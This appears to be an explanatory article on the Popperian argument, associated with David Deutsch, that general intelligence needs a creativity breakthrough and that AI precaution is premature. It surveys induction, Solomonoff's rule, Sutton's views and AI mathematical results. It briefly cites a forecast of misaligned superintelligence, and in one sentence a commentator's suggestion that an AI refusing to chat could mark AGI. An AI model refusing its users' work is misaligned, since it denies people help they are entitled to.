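# The claim that general intelligence needs a creativity breakthrough, and what it implies for AI precaution

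## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, however it does so. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) often use the term differently. Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at solutions to problems and then criticise the guesses. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computation, built on that view and came to see general intelligence as the ability to create new explanations. He thinks that current AI has none of this ability and that nobody yet knows how to build a machine that has it. Some who agree with him also argue that current AI cannot be a dangerous agent, so calls to restrain its development come too early.

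The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Definition premise: general intelligence is creativity in Deutsch's sense, the ability to produce new explanations that neither the inputs nor the design of the system contained.
2. Incapacity premise: current machine learning lacks that creativity and cannot acquire it by more of the same training.
3. Danger premise: only a creative entity could be a dangerous agent in its own right.
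4. Timing premise: because the missing idea is unknown and unpredictable, precautions against such an agent are premature.
5. Conclusion: restraint on present AI is premature.

The numbered argument is a reconstruction, because proponents have spread its premises over books, essays and long interviews. Precaution here means restraint or safeguards adopted before anyone has proved harm, from required testing to a halt in training. The conclusion concerns agentic risk, the risk that an AI system causes harm by pursuing goals its developers and users did not intend. The four premises don't cover harm from human misuse, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware.

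The later sections cover the questions each premise raises, in the order given here. The first questions concern the incapacity premise. They are why machine learning would be unable to create explanations, what AI has discovered and how much people contributed, and how AI systems score on tests of creativity and research judgement. Whether the new discoveries refute the claim also depends on the definition premise, because a defender can reply that a discovery without an explanation does not count. The danger premise depends on whether an AI without creativity can pursue harmful goals, and on whether a creative AI would be a person rather than a danger. The timing premise depends on whether a missing breakthrough makes precaution premature.

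### Popper on how knowledge grows

Popper called his position critical rationalism and summed it up in the schema P1 → TT → EE → P2. Someone has a problem (P1), proposes a tentative theory (TT), and eliminates errors (EE) through criticism and testing. This leaves a new problem (P2), often a deeper one.

In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit drifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, but observers searched for the planet and never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein instead guessed that mass curves space and time, and his theory of general relativity gave the right drift without an extra planet. The theory then passed tests that could have refuted it, including the 1919 measurements of starlight bending near the Sun. It also left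 physicists with the new problem of reconciling it with quantum theory. The records of Mercury's positions had been available for decades, but they did not contain the idea of curved space.

Popper rejected the common assumption that science works by induction, the supposed process of drawing general theories from repeated observations. He denied that induction exists at all, partly for a logical reason that goes back to David Hume. No number of white swans entails that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes the statement. Evidence can therefore count against a theory but cannot establish it, and Popper added that it cannot make the theory probable either. He also argued that observation never comes first, because without a problem or an expectation there is nothing to look for. He once opened a lecture by telling physics students to observe carefully and write down what they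 had observed, and they naturally asked what they were supposed to observe.

Many philosophers and statisticians reject this. They accept Hume's point that induction offers no certainty, but reply that evidence can still raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis through Bayesian updating. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives the Popperian answer that updating can choose among existing guesses but cannot generate new ones. The dispute over AI is nearly the same disagreement, because many machine learning practitioners see their field as induction that works.

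### Explanations, universality and machines

Deutsch adopted Popper's account and asked what makes one explanation better than another. He is interested in explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of how or why something is so. A farmer can reliably predict winter from a calendar without knowing why it comes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch compares two explanations of the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute other gods or motives and still account for winter. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, so each hemisphere receives more sunlight for half the year. Nobody can change the parts of this explanation and still account for the seasons, and it also implies that Australia has summer during the European winter. Deutsch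 calls such explanations hard to vary. He gives this more weight than testability alone, because the myth also makes a testable prediction.

Deutsch also argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In his view, human brains can run any program, subject to limits of speed and memory, and people can extend both with technology. In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and struggle to total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could all create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such differences lie in people's ideas, interests and culture, which they can change. Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart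 correlate at about 0.8, and the two did not reach agreement.

Deutsch uses "creativity" more strictly than people do in everyday speech, and he does not think new behaviour is enough to show it. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle, something it has never seen another cat do, and suggested that the cat had guessed and tested. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes supply a sophisticated program for coping with unfamiliar surroundings, and that the next cat in the same position would do the same. A defender of the claim can argue similarly about AI, attributing almost any surprising output to knowledge that was already in the system.

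Deutsch also thinks nobody can define creativity strictly. As he told the investor Naval Ravikant in *The Deutsch Files I*, any definition would amount to a formal system, and a machine built to satisfy it could never get outside that system. The definition premise therefore describes creativity without giving a test that a laboratory could run. This makes the premise harder to refute with counterexamples, but it also makes it hard for anyone, including Deutsch, to say in advance what a machine must do to count as creative.

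Deutsch believes that physics guarantees that machines can, in principle, think. The title of an interview transcript published by Ferriss (2023), *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, lists "The Inevitability of Artificial General Intelligence" among its topics. He explained his reasoning in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation from about the end of 2023 with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. An ordinary computer is a very good approximation to a universal Turing machine, an idealised device that can run any program. Given enough time and memory, such a device can perform any computation that any physical object can perform. Deutsch proved a quantum version of this in the 1980s. A brain is a physical object, so some program exists that does whatever a brain does, including thinking. He also denies that a superintelligence could have ideas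 forever beyond human reach, because nothing can exceed a universal machine except in speed and memory.

The proof shows that a suitable program exists, but not how to find it. Deutsch told Pinker that we lack the knowledge to write it. An AI developer could accept all of this and answer that nobody needs to write the program by hand, because training may find it.

### How current models are made

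Today's leading systems start as large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network text and have it predict what comes next. Slides from the University of Oxford's *AI @ Oxford* (2025) describe this as taking in vast amounts of text, then training on what is left out. The network assigns a probability p to the word (strictly, the fragment of a word) that actually followed, and the penalty is −log p. This is close to zero for a confident correct prediction, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 4.6 for p = 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats over a large part of everything people have written. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, points out that if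 people have discussed a problem online, a model tested on it may simply have memorised the answer.

Developers then train the model further, partly on human judgements of which answers are better. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can check. Developers set a calculation with a known result, code that must pass certain tests, or a theorem whose proof a computer can verify. The model makes many attempts, and the training raises the probability of the steps that led to success. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find solutions that no person wrote. Models also learn in this way to write out long working before they answer, which developers call reasoning or thinking.

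Finally, developers turn models into agents. A surrounding program passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a code runner and feeds the results back. Given a goal, the model can then plan, act, check what happened and try again, sometimes for hours.

This cycle of attempt, check and new attempt at least superficially resembles Popper's schema. Deutsch objects that people supply the problem and set the criterion of success, whereas a thinker creates and revises both. He wrote in 2019 that anyone who wanted an AGI would have to abandon the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

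Some non-Popperians also believe something is missing. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in an interview published by CMSWire that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, though he also saw plenty of room for gains from existing methods. He means scientific or engineering advances on the path his company is already following, whereas Deutsch thinks the gap is philosophical and sees no path to closing it.

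### The claim from 2011 to 2026

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argued that AI had made no progress towards general intelligence because nobody understands how creativity works, and that programming it would not be difficult once someone did.

He sharpened this for a wider public in *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon. He argued that the ability that sets human brains apart differs in kind from everything else that programs do, and that programmers cannot specify it the way they specify other functions. io9's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?* summarised his view as being that AI of this sort might arrive some day, but only after a major breakthrough in understanding how human cognition works. Readers on the forum LessWrong, many of whom worried about AI risk, were unimpressed. In the thread *David Deutsch on why we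 don't have AGI yet*, one of them disputed the claim that there had been no progress and named probabilistic graphical models, a way of representing uncertain relationships, as an important advance. Others took the essay as a guide to what to work on. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": A Decade Later*, one of the hosts went back to university for a master's degree in AI because of it.

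In the conversation with Naval, around the turn of 2024, Deutsch said that he used ChatGPT many times a day and had expected such a good chatbot to be decades away. But his view of AGI had not changed. "I see no creativity," he said of the model, which he had just failed to get to put a shirt back on a picture of the young Plato. He said that he would be proved wrong if such a model proved the Riemann conjecture, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and predicted that the models would not do so.

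Deutsch later accepted another test, proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The choice of problem matters most, since he holds that thinking mainly consists of choosing one's motivations. He was still making this argument in 2026. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him on 30 July titled "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".

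The podcaster Brett Hall, who has spent years explaining Deutsch's books and joined Naval in that interview, applied the argument to AI forecasts. He made a long series of videos responding to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research until a superintelligence with the wrong goals emerges by the end of 2027. The Popperian objection is that such a forecast extrapolates the growth of knowledge, which Popper thought nobody could predict. Hall himself treats disobedience as a major sign of AGI. He suggested to Naval that if a future ChatGPT refused to chat, it might well be an AGI, and its makers would discard it as a failed program.

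### How far each proponent goes

The incapacity premise has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that existing AI systems do not create explanations, which is Deutsch's verdict on ChatGPT. The strong form adds that no amount of further training along the same lines will change this. Deutsch holds this too. He told Patel that an AGI could have ideas such as the smartphone, "but no AI could." The conclusion that a halt in training is pointless needs the strong form, because a halt concerns models that nobody has trained yet. If next year's model might become creative through more data and computing power, the harmlessness of this year's model is weak evidence that a halt is pointless.

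Deutsch draws only part of that conclusion. He told Walker that talking about an AGI safety researcher today is like talking about a starship safety researcher, because nobody knows what technology starships will use or how it might fail. He treats safety for ordinary AI as a real but duller subject, comparable to driverless cars, where the public argues over a standard and engineers then meet it. That leaves room for a good deal of regulation. But he does not want to lose ChatGPT "just because somebody thinks it's going to kill us", and he distrusts blanket stops in general. When Patel asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, he allowed that a pause until laboratories were safer could be reasonable in principle, but he was "very suspicious" of making every laboratory stop and meet a single criterion.

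Some of Deutsch's readers argue that AGI cannot emerge from scaling and so cannot take anyone by surprise, and they oppose slowing AI down. Among them are people from effective altruism, a movement that counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns, who shared that concern until they read Deutsch. These readers also argue that regulation protects the established laboratories and drives innovation to other countries. This economic argument does not draw on Popper, and it could be right or wrong whether or not general intelligence needs a creativity breakthrough.

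People can be relaxed about AI risk without accepting Deutsch's theory. Pinker agreed with most of what Deutsch said about safety, yet he considers AGI an incoherent idea, and he called a poem on electrons that Deutsch had put on his website "pretty creative". He also advised people to build AI as tools rather than as agents, but developers have since put much of their effort into agents.

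## Why would machine learning be unable to create explanations?

The strong form of the claim that machine learning cannot create explanations covers models nobody has trained yet, so examining today's systems cannot settle it. Its defenders need general reasons why training could never produce creativity. They argue that theories do not come from data, that a program cannot do more than its specification requires, and that engineers cannot build what they do not understand. Critics have answers to each argument, and some of the best start from Deutsch's own ideas.

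### Do theories come from data?

In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch recalled that every time he had looked at a calendar, thousands of times in all, the year began with 19. When the year first began with 20, he was not surprised, and he expected the next year beginning with 19 to be 17,000 years away, an interval nobody has experienced. If people learned by assuming that the future will resemble the past, he should have expected years to keep beginning with 19. He concluded that his expectation came from an explanation of how people number years, which he could not have got from repetition.

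The example refutes the crude rule that whatever has always happened will keep happening, but few statisticians use that rule. People who have watched the years pass have also seen 1989 turn into 1990, and 99 give way to 100 on house numbers and pages. A method that looks for one pattern behind all of these will predict that 2000 follows 1999. Popperians reply that the decision to treat calendars and page numbers as the same kind of thing does not come from the data either. The philosopher David Miller defends this point in *Machine Guessing*, arguing that any experience is so complex that people can generalise from it in countless ways, with different results. He concludes that "induction" is a label for many unrelated acts of generalising, and that there is no such method.

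Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, apply the point to machine learning. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which the dogs nearly always sit on grass. It may treat a green background as a sign of a dog, and then fail to recognize a dog indoors. It never forms an explanation of what a dog is. They conclude that without a breakthrough in philosophy, all the data and computing power in the universe would not turn such a system into an AGI.

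The best-developed reply dates from the 1960s, when the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for weighing every computable pattern at once. Treat everything observed so far as a string of symbols x. Consider every program p that a universal computer could run, and keep those whose output begins with x. The weight of x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs that remain and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (The sum counts only as much of each program as the computer needs to print x, which keeps the total at or below 1.) The probability that the next symbol is b is M(xb) divided by M(x). Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short programs dominate, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight.

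For the calendar, the rule strongly favours the right answer, 2000. The programs "count up by one" and "count up by one, but go back to 1900 after 1999" both print the years from 1900 to 1999 correctly, but the second needs an additional instruction. If that instruction takes ten bits, the first program gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. Solomonoff also proved that if some computable process generates the observations, the expected total error of the predictions stays finite however long the sequence runs, so the predictions converge on the correct probabilities.

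In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter argue that Solomonoff's rule solves the problem of induction. The rule also undermines one argument for Popper's conclusion that evidence cannot make a theory probable, as Hutter explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Suppose a fraction θ of all ravens is black, and before looking at any we treat every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The law that all ravens are black corresponds to θ = 1. That is a single point among infinitely many, so its probability is 0, and no amount of updating can raise it. After a million black ravens we would be almost certain that the next one will be black, while still giving the law a probability of 0. Solomonoff's rule avoids this because it gives every computable hypothesis a starting probability above 0. A counterexample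 still refutes the law, as Popper held. In *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015), the law's starting probability is the total weight of the programs that never print a non-black raven, and a single non-black raven eliminates them all.

One of several Popperian objections came up in a LessWrong discussion, *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats Solomonoff's rule as an ideal of reasoning, but its hypotheses are programs that output predictions, and a program can predict without explaining anything. The winning program might simulate the whole world and be as hard to understand as the world itself. A critic in the thread also asked what it means to assign a program a probability, since a short program is not obviously more likely to be true. A defender answered that what matters is the combined weight of all the programs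 that implement roughly the same function, and that the surviving programs should share reality's structure because reality generates the observations.

The rule also depends on the programming language. Hutter discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that means green until some date and blue afterwards. In English, "emeralds are green" is shorter than the statement that they will change colour, but that statement can be the shorter one in a language that has "grue" as a basic word. Defenders reply that translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, c, so the choice of language changes any weight by a factor of at most 2^c. Enough data will outweigh that factor, but people and machines have to judge on limited data.

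No computer can carry out Solomonoff's rule exactly, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print x. The defender in the LessWrong thread conceded that the rule gives only a trivial answer to where new hypotheses come from, since it starts with all of them, and that a realistic intelligence would need an interesting answer. This is the question Deutsch cares about, but Popper did not answer it either. The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) points out that a Popperian still has to decide which of a huge number of possible guesses to consider.

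### What evidence can and cannot add

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, gives the Popperian case against machine learning a mathematical form, relying partly on an argument that Popper and Miller published in 1983. Take the hypothesis h that ten particular ravens are all black, and the evidence e that the first nine are. If we again treat all values of θ as equally likely, e raises the probability of h from 1/11 (about 0.09) to 10/11 (about 0.91). Popper and Miller argued that this increase is not inductive support. They split h into two statements that are jointly equivalent to it, "h or e" and "h or not e". The evidence logically entails "h or e", so its support for that part is deductive. They regarded "h or not e" as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, and e lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.91. They concluded that evidence never supports the part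 of a hypothesis that goes beyond it.

Most Bayesians reject the division. They say the natural way to describe what h adds to e is that the tenth raven is black, and the probability of that rises from 0.50 to 0.91. A Popperian can reply that it rises only because the starting assumption implies that ravens tend to resemble one another. If we had treated each raven as a separate coin toss, the probability for the tenth would have stayed at 0.50 after any number of black ones. Bayesians accept this, so both sides agree that evidence favours a prediction only given assumptions that do not come from that evidence. Thomas classes the choice of such assumptions as a conjecture.

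Thomas also uses a theorem about cause and effect. A storm often follows a falling barometer because low air pressure causes both. The same records of readings and storms would also fit a theory in which barometers cause storms. The two theories predict different results if someone pushes the needle down by hand, but no calculation on the records alone can show which is right. A system that only observes therefore cannot, in general, learn what its actions would do.

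The theorem applies when a system has only passive observations and no causal assumptions. A language model's training text includes many reports of what happened when people intervened, along with their explanations. Agents can also run their own experiments, at least in software. A defender of the argument can say that a model learning from such text relies on causal knowledge that people created. But that objection is about where the model's knowledge came from, and the theorem does not show that the model can never add to it.

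Using Popper's view against machine learning also creates a tension, because Velthoven and Marcus say that AI works by induction, while Popper said that induction does not exist. If he was right, trained networks must succeed on new examples by some other means. Miller is more consistent. He maintains that any procedure for going beyond the data is itself a guess about what will work, and that the success of learning machines does not vindicate induction. On his account, machine learning might be an elaborate form of guessing, in which case the impossibility of induction is no reason to think it must fail.

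### Can a program exceed its specification?

In *Creative blocks*, Deutsch used an example to show why programmers cannot write a specification for creativity, which would state what output a program should give for each input. Suppose we want a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from the motion of galaxies. If we gave the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, none would be new, because we would have created them already.

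But a specification can be a test that answers must pass, rather than a list of the answers. For example, the factors of 3,233 can be specified as two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 3,233, and anyone can check that 53 and 61 qualify. For a number with hundreds of digits, checking is still easy, but finding the factors can be beyond any existing computer. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses this example, even though its main thesis is that language models fall short of Solomonoff's ideal. The number determines its factors, but a person or machine with limited computing power does not automatically know them. Similarly, a program can check a mathematical proof that nobody had thought of.

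Deutsch makes a stronger version of the argument about explanations in particular. He quotes Popper's view that there is no criterion of truth, and infers that nobody can write a test that accepts every good explanation and no others. He agrees that thinking is a kind of search through a space of ideas, but says its goals keep changing. Chess programs, by contrast, have improved since Alan Turing's 1948 design by focusing more and more narrowly on moves that lead to a fixed goal. An AGI could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead of a win.

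On this version of the argument, a trained system may find new solutions but cannot find new problems. Its weak point is that a trained system need not pursue the fixed criterion used to train it. Natural selection has only ever favoured leaving descendants, yet some people choose celibacy and others devote their lives to number theory. Similarly, pretraining penalises a model only for how it predicts the next word, but some of those words were written by scientists choosing problems and abandoning old aims. Predicting them well may require a process that works like the scientists' own choosing. Whether training produces such a process is an empirical question, so the argument about specifications cannot settle it.

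Thomas gives another reason to think that a trained model cannot go beyond what its designers gave it. A network's architecture, its vocabulary and the length of text it can take in define a family of possible models, one for each setting θ of the parameters. Training changes θ, which selects a different member of the family but never adds a new one. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which has a fixed set of functions however often people use it. If no member of the family could correct an error, training cannot correct it until an engineer changes the design.

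The argument proves less than it appears to, because the family is so large. A language model assigns some positive probability to every text that fits within its length limit. If a correct theory of dark matter fits, the model could in principle write it, so the difficulty is finding it among an astronomical number of alternatives. A brain also has a limited number of neurons and a largely inherited design, and Deutsch does not think this prevents people from having new ideas. Thomas counts external memory as a change to the family that engineers have to make, and they have now made it, since agents can write files, read them later and run programs they wrote.

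### Is training a form of conjecture and criticism?

Popper compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection, and Miller describes science as "blind variation and selective retention", in which reason helps with selection. Machine learning also improves through error. If it works in the same way, Popper's theory supports the possibility of creative machines.

Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters in pretraining, only loosely resembles Popper's process of conjecture and refutation. Each step follows the rule θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is how the error L would change with each parameter, and η is a small step size. The algorithm adjusts a single candidate rather than proposing rivals and discarding the ones that fail. Popperians care about this difference because someone who can adjust a theory after each failure never has to give it up. For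 example, a storyteller who learns that Australia's winter falls during Greece's summer can change the details of the Demeter myth to fit.

*Explanatory Learning* (2022) introduced Critical Rationalist Networks, a neural network design influenced by Deutsch's remarks on adjustable theories. On a new problem, these networks can keep or reject each conjecture as data arrive, but cannot adjust it to fit. The researchers made them partly by gradient descent, so a process of adjustment can produce a system that works by conjecture and rejection. A Popperian who objects to gradient descent as a theory of knowledge still has to examine what the resulting network does when it runs.

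Reinforcement learning matches Popper's scheme more closely. The model's many attempts provide the variation, the checker selects among them, and the update retains what worked. Deutsch objects that people supply both the problem and the checker. This is a serious limitation, but a different one from being unable to vary and select.

### Richard Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, drew a similar line in June 2026. His talk *AI Creativity and Discovery*, recorded for a workshop on AI and science, began with a joke about a referee who finds a researcher's work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. Sutton applied this to generative AI, including language models and image generators. These systems learn by supervised learning, which means imitating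 examples. He argued that any quality in their output comes from the examples, and any departure from the examples is random.

Sutton defines discovery as trying many things (variation), seeing which work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention), an idea he credits to earlier writers such as the psychologist Donald Campbell. Generative models have variation, because they choose each word partly at random. He says they lack evaluation, because pretraining gives them no way to judge their output while they are running. He also argues that gradient descent cannot make discoveries, because its only variation comes from the parameters' random starting values, and the effect of that variation fades as the network loses the ability to learn.

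A Popperian could agree with most of this, but Sutton's view of reinforcement learning is the opposite of Deutsch's. Sutton calls reinforcement learning basically "this discovery ability" in a computational agent. He says several systems have already found things that were both novel and good, including DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, its theorem prover AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He also says developers have augmented some language models beyond generative AI, and that his criticism applies to a system only to the extent that it relies on supervised learning.

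That qualification covers much of the current field, since reinforcement learning and tools are now standard for leading language models. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) accepts the core of the talk but argues that Sutton's own counterexamples defeat the part about language models. One of them, Claude Code, is a language model with tools. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor he also listed, raises a different problem for his argument, because DeepMind trained it mainly by supervised learning on structures that laboratories had already determined. He could answer that the novelty lies in applying a learned pattern to new proteins, but that would mean supervised learning can produce results that are both new and good.

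Sutton's claim that a pretrained model cannot evaluate its output while running is also open to doubt. Human writing includes many reviews, corrections and abandoned drafts. A model that learns to continue such writing may learn to criticise its own earlier sentences, and people can test how well it does this. He is right where judgement is unreliable, because without a dependable check there is no way to tell which variations to keep. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* notes that nobody knows how far the approach extends beyond programming, games and other tasks with clear tests. Much of theoretical physics lacks such tests.

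A further objection is that reinforcement learning only makes more likely what the pretrained model could already have produced. This is literally true, since the pretrained model gives every text some probability, but that probability can be so small that the model would never produce the text in practice. If a solution needs 100 steps and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right, it will succeed once in 10^100 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed about once in 170 attempts.

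Sutton and Deutsch disagree most deeply about goals. Sutton says only a system with an explicit goal can make discoveries without people, and he urges scientists to share their goals with AI. Deutsch says developers must stop training systems to a testable objective. They also disagree about how much is missing. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He thinks the largest gap is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends without losing old skills, and he called that loss "totally curable".

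### Can anyone build what they do not understand?

Velthoven and Marcus quote Deutsch, who compares expecting AGI without a theory to expecting skyscrapers to fly once they are tall enough. Adding floors makes a building taller, but flight requires knowledge that the builders don't have. The comparison works if creativity has nothing to do with what developers are scaling, which is the point in dispute. But engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat, and Conscious Entities suggested in 2015 that AI might also work before anyone has a theory of it.

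Biological evolution is a more direct counterexample. It produced creative people without foresight or a theory of creativity. Deutsch accepts this, and calls it the only known case of thought beginning anywhere in the universe. In his unusual account of how it happened, innovation cannot have provided much of an evolutionary advantage, because human tools hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years and in a typical generation nobody invented anything.

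Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy existing ideas faithfully. A child who watches an adult make fire sees him cut a groove in some wood and gather dry kindling. To make fire in different circumstances, the child has to guess what each action is for, and correct the guess when the fire does not light. People who guessed better acquired more of their culture's knowledge and survived more often. In Deutsch's account, most early societies then suppressed the use of creativity for anything new.

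This explains why creativity took so long to show itself, but it does not show that builders must first understand what they are building. If anything, it counts against that claim, because pretraining also rewards the faithful reproduction of culture, in the form of text, and by Deutsch's account selection for copying culture is how creativity first arose. Deutsch could reasonably reply that a child sees only a few fires and has to guess their purpose, while a model is trained on trillions of words and may be able to reproduce the surface of the text without working out its purpose. He distinguishes imitation from "aping", the copying of movements without understanding, and says that aping works only for simple behaviour.

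That distinction creates a problem for Deutsch, however. In 2019 he wrote that no AI could imitate novel complex behaviours and that doing so is impossible without understanding. Current models can carry out an unfamiliar multi-step procedure after reading a description of it. Deutsch would have to say either that these procedures are not new to the model or that complex imitation is possible without understanding. The second answer would undermine the reason he gave for thinking that copying produced creativity.

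The argument from evolution also has limits that do not depend on Deutsch's arguments. Evolution shows that an unplanned process can produce creativity, but it had billions of years and vast populations, so it does not show that a training run could do so at an affordable cost. Its success may also have been luck. Only creative beings ask how creativity arose, so we would find ourselves on a planet where it did even if the same process almost always fails.

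Deutsch considered repeating the process by letting ape-like AIs evolve in a virtual world. He objected that if the experiment succeeded it would be the most immoral in history, because of the suffering along the way, but he didn't say that it could not succeed. He had made a technical objection to evolutionary algorithms in *Creative blocks*, arguing that a program could not evolve to pass for a person unless the judges were already as intelligent as people. But natural selection produced people without intelligent judges, and developers now have both human judges and an enormous written record of human thought to train against.

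### Could training find the right program?

Deutsch's proof of universality implies that some program would make an ordinary computer think. Conscious Entities disagrees, arguing that thought depends on recognising things, and that recognition cannot follow rules because we would first have to recognise what the rules applied to. A reader answered that this regress can end in simple processes built into the brain. In any case, Deutsch cannot use the argument, since it would rule out thinking machines altogether. If he is right that the program exists, the strong incapacity premise amounts to the claim that training will not find it.

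Model size is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *Creative blocks* Deutsch argued that the information for general intelligence must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Those differences may work only in combination with what the two species share, but the whole human genome has only about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to less than 800 megabytes. Large language models occupy hundreds of gigabytes. The comparison is rough, because the genome needs a cell to read it and intelligence needs a childhood to develop, but it suggests that a compact starting program would be enough.

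The better argument for Deutsch's view is that training might be unable to reach a creative program. Gradient descent moves only where a small change brings a small improvement. If creativity is all or nothing, as Deutsch believes, half of a creative program might be no better at predicting text than none of it, so no series of small improvements would lead to the whole program. But evolution faced the same difficulty, since it too keeps only changes that help, or at least do no harm, at the time. Deutsch described a way round it in *The Beginning of Infinity*, which he called the jump to universality. People improved number systems, alphabets and calculating machines little by little for limited purposes, until one more small change made the system universal. He believes that the human brain made such a jump too. His theory therefore allows that a system which developers improve for narrow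 reasons could become a universal explainer without anyone intending it. To uphold the strong premise, he would have to show why neural networks are an exception.

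## What has AI discovered, and how much did people contribute?

In 2026 AI systems solved a series of open problems, most of them in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These fields suit AI partly because a computer can check the results. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if every step follows from what came before. People still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the original problem.

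Human involvement varied a great deal. In one case a model found an algorithm with no human input, while in another a mathematician guided the approach for most of a proof.

### An algorithm with no human input

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition involves at most three variables, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". There are 2^n ways to assign true or false to n variables, so checking them all for 100 variables would take about 10^30 attempts. Better algorithms had cut this to roughly 1.31^n, which is still exponential. Around 2000, computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm could avoid exponential growth. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm would need at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest inputs, for some fixed number δ above zero. Researchers then relied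 on it to argue that many other problems were hard.

In October 2026, models at two companies refuted the exponential time hypothesis with 3-SAT algorithms whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. According to Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October and published a Lean version with it, according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). The companies reached the result independently, according to Natalia Samoilova (2026) in the Russian science magazine N + 1. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

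The algorithm is only of theoretical interest. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. He also read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

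### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, from May 2026, needed almost as little human help, and mathematicians have examined it more closely than most AI results. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points in the plane. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In general, a row gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n when n is large.

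Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4² and we can swap the two numbers and change their signs. If we shrink the grid by a factor of 5, those 12 neighbours are at distance 1, which gives about 6n pairs. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, is a sum of two squares in 32 ways, counting order and signs, so shrinking a grid by √1,105 gives about 16n pairs. A product of t different primes that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 gives 4 × 2^t neighbours.

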